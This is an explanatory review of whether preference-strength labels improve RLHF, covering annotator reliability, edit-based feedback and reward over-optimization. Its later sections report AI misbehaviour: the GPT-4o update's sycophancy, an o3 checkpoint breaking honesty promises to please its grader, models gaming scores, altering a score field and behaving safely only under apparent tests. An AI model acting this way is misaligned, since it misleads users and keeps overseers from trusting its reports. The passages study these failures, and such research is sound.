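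Critiques can also express how much an error matters, for example by describing a wrong dose as dangerous and a clumsy sentence as minor. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* finds that the written comments in HelpSteer3 help explain the size of annotators' scores. But Song and colleagues' methods still rely on an ordinary numerical score to decide which revisions are good. If that score gives the two errors equal weight, much of the training will too.

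### Learning from edits

Users of writing and coding assistants often edit the output, which gives developers free feedback. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit supplies three kinds of evidence: a text to imitate, a preference for the edited version over the draft, and a penalty based on how much the user changed.

They tested the first two with language models playing the users. Thorough users fixed everything they disliked, while partial users fixed only some of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough user later had to do, relative to the length of the draft.

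| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edited text and draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating the edited text barely helped with summaries when users had left flaws in it. DPO only needs the edited text to be better than the draft, and it did best on emails. Combining imitation and DPO worked far better on summaries.

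Misra and colleagues analyzed reinforcement learning on the editing cost but did not test it, because it was hard to implement. They used the cost only to choose between finished models during use. Editing cost is a flawed measure of preference strength. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" deletes one character, while smoothing a clumsy paragraph may replace forty words. The long edit shows that the user cared enough to do the work, but the short one took so little effort that it shows almost nothing about how much more the user would have done.

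Drafts also influence the people who edit them. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), an assistant wrongly assumes that a user likes a question-and-answer format. The user rewrites the draft for young children but keeps the format. An assistant that learned from this edit would take its own mistake for the user's preference.

### Obstacles and replies

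All these methods need a model of how people make mistakes. If the editor skips a dose check because she is tired, a method that assumes she acts rationally will infer that the check is worth little to her. This assumption can be far off. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, simulated players that aimed only to maximize reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with those players did worst when paired with other simulated players.

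One team combined imitation of real people with planning. They needed only 18 recorded sessions from five people to build a player that finished 26% in three minutes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead trains people to judge in the way the algorithm assumes. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Training people this way makes labels easier to interpret, but it can replace their own way of judging with the developer's.

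Computation is another obstacle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) explains that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, and that earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, perform well but aren't guaranteed to be optimal. Proponents can reply that an assistant needs to be useful rather than optimal, and the Minecraft results support this.

Nobody has yet shown that this carries over to current language models, but Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how it might. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. For coding, tests that the user can't see could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed. The plan depends on simulated users who are as vague, forgetful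 and inconsistent as real ones. It also needs a scoring rule that reflects how serious a failure is, and a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't.

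## How reliably people can report preference strength

Every proposal that collects strength information assumes that people know how strongly they prefer one answer over another and can report it accurately. Researchers can test a report by asking the same person again, asking other people, asking in a different format, or checking whether the report predicts what the person does. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, an annotator who mistakes length for quality may give the same grades every time without measuring what the developer wanted.

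### Asking the same person again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate both about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer three days later | Rate |
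|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone who picked among the five options at random would prefer the same answer 40% of the time. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to show that it is real. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 22 points, and the judgments came from only ten people. The test also measures only which answer people preferred, so it doesn't show how often people who said "much better" said so again.

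Numerical scores allow a more direct test of how reliably people report preference strength. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of such exchanges, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. For the median annotator, the scores differed that much in 56% of pairs, so the people who contributed the most pairs must have been more consistent than most.

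People can repeat a graded judgment fairly well when the question is narrow. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. This suggests that rating scales can work, but not that people can report preferences as reliably, because quality is harder to define than similarity.

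### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers have different causes, which call for different remedies.

A person with no preference may still answer because the form requires it. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. A developer should discard such answers or give them little weight.

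A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and 54, on separate occasions, to the same neutral AI reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which the annotator noticed first. Constructed preferences contain some information, but changing the wording or order can alter them.

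A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and it predicts what the person does. It can still be weak or differ from other people's. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish all of these preferences from measurement artifacts, such as the answer an annotator gives after misreading the task.

They applied these categories to 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled views. One annotator had given the same greeting and routine reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. These percentages cover only inconsistent judgments, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in RLHF data. The team also classified cases partly by content, treating a large change in score as a non-attitude if the exchange gave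 no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference if it raised competing considerations.

One test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

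Removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency would not average out in a large sample as random noise would.

The 18.6% figure probably overstates the damage from inconsistency, because removing any large group of annotators would flip some close votes. The measure of consistency may also favor people who give high ratings. If someone rates almost everything between 90 and 100, their ratings of two similar prompts can never differ by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

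### Agreement between people

Disagreement between annotators is weaker evidence of unreliability than one annotator's change of mind, because two people can sincerely want different things. The disagreement still matters if a developer plans to train on one person's label as if it represented everyone.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. The annotators' raw grades, on the scale from −3 to 3, had a kappa of 0.489, which is moderate. Filtering raised kappa in two steps.

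| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All grades | 0.489 |
| Three most similar grades for each pair, without pairs where these differ by more than 2 | 0.843 |
| Same, without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

The filtering removes disagreement, so 0.878 measures agreement in the remaining data rather than people's ability to grade. Even if annotators had graded at random, keeping only sets of three grades within 2 points of one another would guarantee a kappa of at least 0.71, provided all six grades were equally common among those kept. Only 10% of pairs failed that rule, so the annotators were clearly not guessing, but 0.489 is the better measure of how well people agree.

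The second filter removes pairs where annotators preferred different answers, such as grades of −1, −1 and 1. Before filtering, 22% of pairs had an average grade that rounded to 0. Many of these pairs probably contain two answers of similar quality, so the filter makes agreement look better partly by removing weak preferences.

Even the raw figure combines two kinds of disagreement. Two grades that are 2 points apart can favor different answers (−1 and 1) or the same answer with different strength (1 and 3).

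In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed well, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.83. Calling a tie means judging that the difference is too small to matter, so these people agreed less about how strong a preference was than about which answer was better.

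Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Agreement on numerical ratings varies widely. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports three annotators whose average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Their agreement was almost zero on a measure that treats such differences in how people use the scale as disagreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine annotators' ratings of language model responses had an average correlation of 0.967. The range of answer quality may be one reason for such differences. When a test mixes excellent and useless answers,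 everyone's ratings rise and fall together, while similar answers leave more room for taste and error.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) estimated how many people's ratings a developer would need to average to get a reliable score. Participants scored pairs of chatbot answers with a slider from 1 to 100. For written answers, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, where 1 would mean that ratings depend only on the answer, not the rater. Averaging about nine people's ratings raised reliability to 0.74.

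### Conflicts between ratings and choices

If people have a stable sense of quality, they should choose the answer they rate higher. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings from 1 to 7 with direct choices for 500 pairs of answers. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs.

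That 14.2% understates the disagreement, because both formats produced a winner for only 41.5% of the pairs, and in those pairs the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between people, since 13 people did the rating and 13 others did the choosing. Even within the choosing group, one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when one side called a tie. Conflicts between the formats were more common when the ratings were close together.

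The feedback format can still change which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate against a reference model, according to human evaluators.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose between answers | Gain when people rated answers |
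|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices looks twice as effective as training on ratings when the test uses choices, but slightly less effective when the test uses ratings. A developer comparing numeric and binary feedback should therefore test the resulting models in both formats.

Several studies collected both scores and choices from the same people. Broukhim and colleagues' participants scored two answers, then chose one or called a tie. For written answers, the two scores differed by an average of 41.7 points when participants chose a winner and 3.3 when they called a tie. Scores and choices were therefore closely related, though participants who had just entered two scores could easily make their choice match. For spoken versions of the same answers, the scores differed by an average of only 27.9 points when participants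 chose a winner. A 20-point gap may therefore indicate different strengths of preference for written and spoken answers.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues combined the annotators' grades and found that 93.4% of strong preferences coincided with a difference of 3 or 4 points in helpfulness. But 7.4% of pairs showed no overall preference despite a helpfulness difference of at least one point. Averaging over several annotators also hides how often each one was inconsistent.

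Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Comparisons remained more reliable when the team equalized the number of judgments. But they didn't place different categories of painting on a common scale, so the team used the ratings that experts agreed on to create one.

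People's scores and rankings can conflict without either being a mistake. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce et al., 2023) reports that grant reviewers often rank proposals in a different order from their own scores. One reason is that people score each item against similar items that come to mind. A reviewer may score one proposal against ambitious projects and another against routine ones, then reverse their order when comparing them directly. Similarly, an annotator could rate a short answer highly as a summary and a long one modestly as an essay, yet prefer the essay.

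### Preference reversals

Economists have used gambles to study such conflicts for decades. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so both are worth $9 on average. People often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In many experiments, those who choose the safer bet do this more than half the time, according to *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (2021).

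The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, is much rarer. Careless mistakes alone would not easily explain this imbalance. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when naming a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing.

Experience reduces preference reversals but doesn't eliminate them. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the gambles being played before they decided. The usual reversal became less common, but it still occurred more often than the opposite one.

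Whitfill and Slocum's WTP protocol prevents reversals within a pair, because labelers rank the answers before they type an amount. Reversals could still occur between prompts. A labeler might offer $8 for better style on one prompt and $5 for a corrected dose on another, yet keep the corrected dose if they could keep only one. Chatbot answers don't come with a cash prize that could distort the price, so evidence from gambles doesn't show how common these reversals would be. Developers could find out by asking labelers to choose between improvements they have already priced.

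### Hypothetical payments

A stated amount should also predict what someone would really pay, but people usually overstate it, which is called hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues pooled 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) and found that the median ratio of stated to real amounts was 1.35, with much larger ratios in some cases. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered 77 studies in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (2020) and found an average overstatement of about 21%.

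Overstatement is a problem for training when it is uneven. Suppose a labeler would really pay $1 for better style and $10 for correct medical advice, but overstates the first by 35% and the second threefold. The stated amounts are then $1.35 and $30, a ratio of 22 instead of 10. The large differences between studies suggest that overstatement varies, but those studies covered different goods and used different methods, so they don't show how much one person's overstatement varies between chatbot answers.

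Even real payments would measure only how much people want an answer, not how good it is, because people can willingly pay for one that flatters or misleads them.

### What unreliable reports mean for training

Unreliable strength reports are the biggest problem for methods that treat each number as a target. If a slider score depends mostly on who gave it and what they noticed that day, a squared-error loss trains the reward model to reproduce those effects. Pooling scores from many similar prompts doesn't remove biases that people share. For example, participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study gave longer answers higher scores.

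But binary labels come from the same people, and discarding the strength of a preference doesn't make the choice more reliable. In the test with ten people, if every changed judgment was a switch to the other answer and the two sessions were independent, the rates of 58.6% and 73.9% imply that people make their usual choice about 71% of the time when they call an answer "slightly better" and 85% when they call it "much better". The "slightly better" labels would then have about twice the error rate of the "much better" ones, yet ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight.

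Broukhim and colleagues found a similar pattern between people. One person's ratings gave the same winner as the full group's on 76% to 78% of prompts where AI judges found a large difference between the two answers, and on 49% to 52% of prompts where they found little difference.

A strength label can therefore help a developer decide which choices to trust, even if it poorly measures how much people care. For this use, choices labeled "much better" only have to be more reliable than those labeled "slightly better", and how far apart the two labels are doesn't matter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses strength this way, testing its models only on pairs that people had labeled "much better".

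This use also has limits. A quarter of the "much better" judgments had changed three days later, and an annotator without medical training can be confident about the wrong dose. Stated strength improved Kaufmann and colleagues' reward models only slightly, though each annotator had only two levels to choose from. Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two AI models that wrote the answers were close in general quality as when they were far apart. That is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a good model and a poor one can give similar answers to an easy question.

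Discarding weak or disputed judgments has drawbacks. Pairs that people find almost equal can teach a reward model to give similar scores to both responses, but not if the developer removes all such pairs. Filtering for agreement can also remove serious conflicts. If two people grade a pair −3 and two grade it 3, the HelpSteer2-Preference procedure drops it, even though all four may hold strong and stable views. Soft labels could keep both kinds of pair in the data without treating them as clear wins.

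Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items to check annotators' consistency. With enough repeats, a developer could measure how often people repeat a judgment of "slightly better" or "much better" on each type of prompt, and set the soft labels accordingly instead of guessing. The same grade might need different soft labels for medical and proofreading prompts.

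## Whether strength information addresses the known failures of RLHF

People could report the strength of their preferences perfectly and still strongly prefer an answer that flatters or misleads them. Whether strength labels would improve alignment therefore depends on what causes RLHF's failures. Training can give too little weight to a sound judgment, rely on a wrong one, or produce a model that optimizes mainly for its score.

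### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can develop when the reward depends on approval, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

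OpenAI trains on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

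Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs data are added with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.6, but with a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Whoever sets that weight decides how much candor to trade for user satisfaction. Strength information could help them set it, for example if well-informed people stated how much warmth they would give up for an honest assessment.

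Asking users how much they liked each answer would probably not have helped. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A user who is delighted to hear that a weak business plan is brilliant would rate that answer highly, and might learn that the plan was weak only after the business fails.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users had reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision. Its remedies include testing for sycophancy before each launch, letting behavior problems block a launch, and giving more weight to expert testing. None of them requires knowing how strongly users prefer an answer.

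### Judgments that people can and can't make

Strength labels can correct how much weight training gives to a judgment, but only if people made that judgment in the first place. Many cases are mixed, because some labelers notice an error and others miss it.

Suppose one answer is accurate and the other contains a persuasive falsehood. A share q of labelers notice the falsehood and prefer the accurate answer by D units. The rest prefer the false answer by P units. A reward model trained on stated amounts with a squared-error loss learns the average,

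gap = q × D − (1 − q) × P.

The accurate answer gets the higher reward when q is greater than P / (P + D), but a reward model trained on choices ranks it higher only when q is greater than 50%.

| Labelers who notice the falsehood | Winner by choices | Learned gap, D = 10 and P = 2 | Learned gap, D = 10 and P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | False answer | −2 | −10 |
| 20% | False answer | 0.4 | −6 |
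| 50% | Tie | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | Accurate answer | 7.6 | 6 |

If labelers who notice a falsehood object to it much more strongly than the others like the false answer, strength labels let a well-informed 20% outweigh the other 80%. This advantage over choices disappears when the labelers who are fooled feel just as strongly. If nobody notices the falsehood, stronger preferences only increase the false answer's lead.

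Which case is more common probably depends on the subject. Labelers may only mildly prefer a pleasant but false remark about a film, while a confident and wrong diagnosis could seem extremely valuable to a worried patient. Developers can address the cause by hiring expert annotators or giving labelers more time or access to sources, so that more of them notice errors. A rubric with a separate item for factual accuracy can also help, if the judge knows the facts.

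### Length and style

Reward models often learn to favor long or elaborate answers. Length differs in almost every comparison, while a serious factual error appears in only some, so a reward model has many more chances to learn about length than about errors. Training then makes answers longer. In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B's answers grew more than fivefold.

Preference strength should help when labelers know that style matters little and grade it accordingly. Whitfill and Slocum's small test with willingness-to-pay data suggests this, since CDPO did better than DPO on substance and worse on style. But labelers who mistake length for thoroughness will report a strong preference for the longer answer. Broukhim and colleagues' participants gave longer answers higher scores, so numeric scores don't remove this bias.

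Even a correctly small weight on length may not stop a model from padding its answers. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer 2 points higher than a wrong one of the same length, and adds 0.3 points for every 100 words. A wrong answer can make up the difference with about 670 extra words. If strength labels reduce the bonus to 0.1 points, it needs 2,000. The model then gains less from padding, but it still gains unless the reward model learns that extra words eventually make an answer worse. The reward model can learn this from comparisons with answers that are far too long.

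### Over-optimization of the reward model

Padding is an example of over-optimization, in which a model's answers get worse while their scores from the reward model keep rising. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, even those the reward model has scored too high. Such errors are most likely on answers unlike the ones people labeled.

Suppose a model gives a good answer 30% of the time, a mediocre answer almost 70% of the time, and, once in 10,000 answers, a strange answer unlike any in the reward model's training data. The good answer has both a learned reward and a true value of 2, and the mediocre answer has 0 for both. The strange answer has a learned reward of 8 but a true value of −5. The standard RLHF solution gives the following results as the KL penalty weakens.

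| KL weight β | Strange answers | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 7.9 | −4.9 |

Labels that compare the good and mediocre answers can't correct the reward model's mistake about the strange one, however precisely they record strength. Strength labels can still reduce the number of such mistakes by helping the reward model learn more from the same data. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C without asking. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry method to reach the same performance.

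A more accurate reward model has fewer errors for training to exploit, but training still pushes the language model toward those that remain. A more direct remedy is to collect new labels on the answers that the language model produces during training. Ordinary pairwise choices would mostly be enough for this, because the urgent task is to rank the strange answers that exploit these errors below the others.

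### How strong preferences can cause harm

Strength information can also make over-optimization worse. In the example above, doubling all the learned rewards while keeping β at 1 would raise the share of strange answers from 9% to 98%, the same effect as halving β. A developer can prevent this by rescaling the rewards or raising β. But a single β can't correct gaps that are too large on only some prompts, such as prompts where a labeler stated an enormous amount by mistake.

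Strength labels that mark most differences between responses as small can reduce how far training pushes the model when the loss has a finite target, as in CDPO and REBEL.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, identify another problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people choose A over B equal the odds of A over C multiplied by the odds of C over B. Suppose people choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. Two reward models learn the second rate exactly but get the first slightly wrong, at 99.99% and 98.01%. The formula then predicts that people choose A over B 99.5% of the time according to one model and 50% according to the other. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher figure, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

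The predictions differ so much because the two learned rates of preferring A to C, though both close to 100%, correspond to reward gaps of 9.2 and 3.9. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every preference model of this general type can become arbitrarily sensitive as choices approach unanimity.

Researchers tested a theory that small changes in preference data can cause large changes in a model's preferences. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. No comparison involved both the first and the third. The trained models' preferences sometimes jumped from almost 0% to almost 100% after a comparatively small change in the data. Not all the jumps occurred where the theory predicts, which the researchers suggest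 may reflect the language model's own biases or difficulties in training. The results therefore only partly support the theory.

"Strong" in this work means nearly unanimous rather than intense. The gap between A and C is 4.6. If people stated it directly, a 10% error would matter much less, changing the predicted rate for A over B from 67% to 56% or 76%. The result is a better argument against estimating large gaps from choice rates than against measuring preference strength. It also applies to soft labels close to 100%, and to DPO when all the choices favor one side.

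Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept less robust predictions or weaken the strongest preferences. They suggest that weakening them may suit general-purpose models, while keeping them may suit models that only suppress unsafe behavior in a limited domain. Weakening them has a drawback for general-purpose models too, because many near-unanimous preferences are against dangerous answers. In their analysis, rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive than pairs, but they cost more to collect.

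### Models that learn to please the grader

The failures above involve a wrong reward, but a model can also learn the wrong lesson from the right reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which adjust their behavior to what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores their outputs. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

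To test whether models were reward-seeking, researchers changed what the models believed about graders and developers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader favors one thing and the developers favor the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The more the copies' behavior differs in line with the grader's preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party, and it identified the correct party each time on short programming tasks.

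They then tested checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
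|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on average. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little or no trend of this kind. This is strong evidence about one training run, although the trend varied between evaluations and the tests used unfinished versions of o3.

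The effect may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on automatic checks. The amount or type of reinforcement learning could explain the different results, but we can't tell which from these two studies.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, whereas a rule such as "make the unit tests pass" helps only with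 programming. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Measuring preference strength more precisely would not remove this cause. Two models that give the same answer for different reasons get the same reward, whether the grader learned from choices, grades or amounts of money. Much of this training also uses automatic checks, which contain no human preferences to measure.

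Better weights could still improve a reward-seeking model's behavior. If strength labels led the grader to penalize broken promises more heavily, the late o3 checkpoint would probably keep more promises, as it did when it believed the grader rewards honesty. But the improvement would depend on what the model believed about the grader. It might break its promises when it thought no one was grading it or the grader could not detect the lie.

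### What current benchmarks miss

Reward model benchmarks mostly test whether the better answer scores higher. The reward model in the over-optimization example would rank every pair of good and mediocre answers correctly. Even if a benchmark of 3,000 pairs included the strange answer once, the error would lower the score by only 0.03 percentage points, yet training could make that answer the model's usual reply. Testing the size of reward gaps is difficult because Kaufmann and colleagues correlate learned gaps with true ones, which requires people's true utilities, and real datasets don't contain those.

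Win rates are an improvement because they test the trained model itself. But a model can raise its win rate by appealing to an AI judge's biases, and if that judge also provided the training labels, the test may reward errors the model learned in training. Human judges can have the same problem, as the users who tried the GPT-4o update did. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good before that launch, but none measured sycophancy specifically.

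*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studies the problem in four controlled environments. Models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised automatic scores, and to alter a score field they could access. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while these shortcuts became more common, so a better score on a general benchmark doesn't rule out that a model has become less honest.

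Alignment tests have a related weakness, because a reward-seeking model will try to pass them. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to choose between the user's preferred coding style and the grader's. It recognized the choice as a test and followed the user. A developer looking only at the code would conclude that the model puts users first.

### A stronger test

A fair test of preference strength would give every method the same annotation budget, in hours or money. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of annotator time and an ordinary comparison takes 3 minutes. The developer could collect 20,000 ordinary choices, about 18,500 choices with a stated strength if stating it adds 8% to the time, or choices on 5,000 pairs with four annotators judging each pair. The methods would also use the same pool of prompts and answers, the same starting model and the same reinforcement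 learning algorithm.

Strength-based methods usually change the loss as well as the labels, so the experiment also needs a control. Each method would be trained once on the real strength labels and once with those labels shuffled among the comparisons, leaving the preferred response in each comparison unchanged. If both versions work equally well, the benefit comes from the loss. The developer should tune β separately for each method and compare models that have moved equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, a method with larger rewards might win or lose only because it moved the model further. Several runs of each method would show how much the results vary by chance.

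The outcomes should cover the failures themselves:

- whether the model corrects a user's false belief when agreeing would please the user more
- whether it admits uncertainty and reports its own mistakes
- how often it gives dangerous advice, and how often it refuses harmless requests
- whether its behavior changes when it believes the grader wants something different

Experts with enough time to check the facts should judge these outcomes without knowing which method produced each answer. They should agree in advance on how serious each type of failure is, because a simple count would treat a wrong drug dose and a minor exaggeration as equal, which is the problem strength labels are meant to solve.

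Serious failures are rare, so the test has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dangerous answers from 5% to 4%, a developer needs about 6,700 independent answers from each model. With 500 prompts, the size of Arena-Hard, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more. A study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI is partly a model for such an experiment, though it tests which behavior to reward and doesn't compare ways of recording preferences. They used reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness, then compared the result with a baseline that used the same amount of compute on more than 50 independent alignment benchmarks.

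The training data could also include known errors, some easy for annotators to spot and others hard. If a model trained on real strength labels does better than one trained on shuffled labels on new prompts with the easy type of error, preference strength helps a model give the right weight to what people notice. If the real labels also increase the number of persuasive falsehoods of the type annotators missed, they are making the model more confident in people's mistakes.
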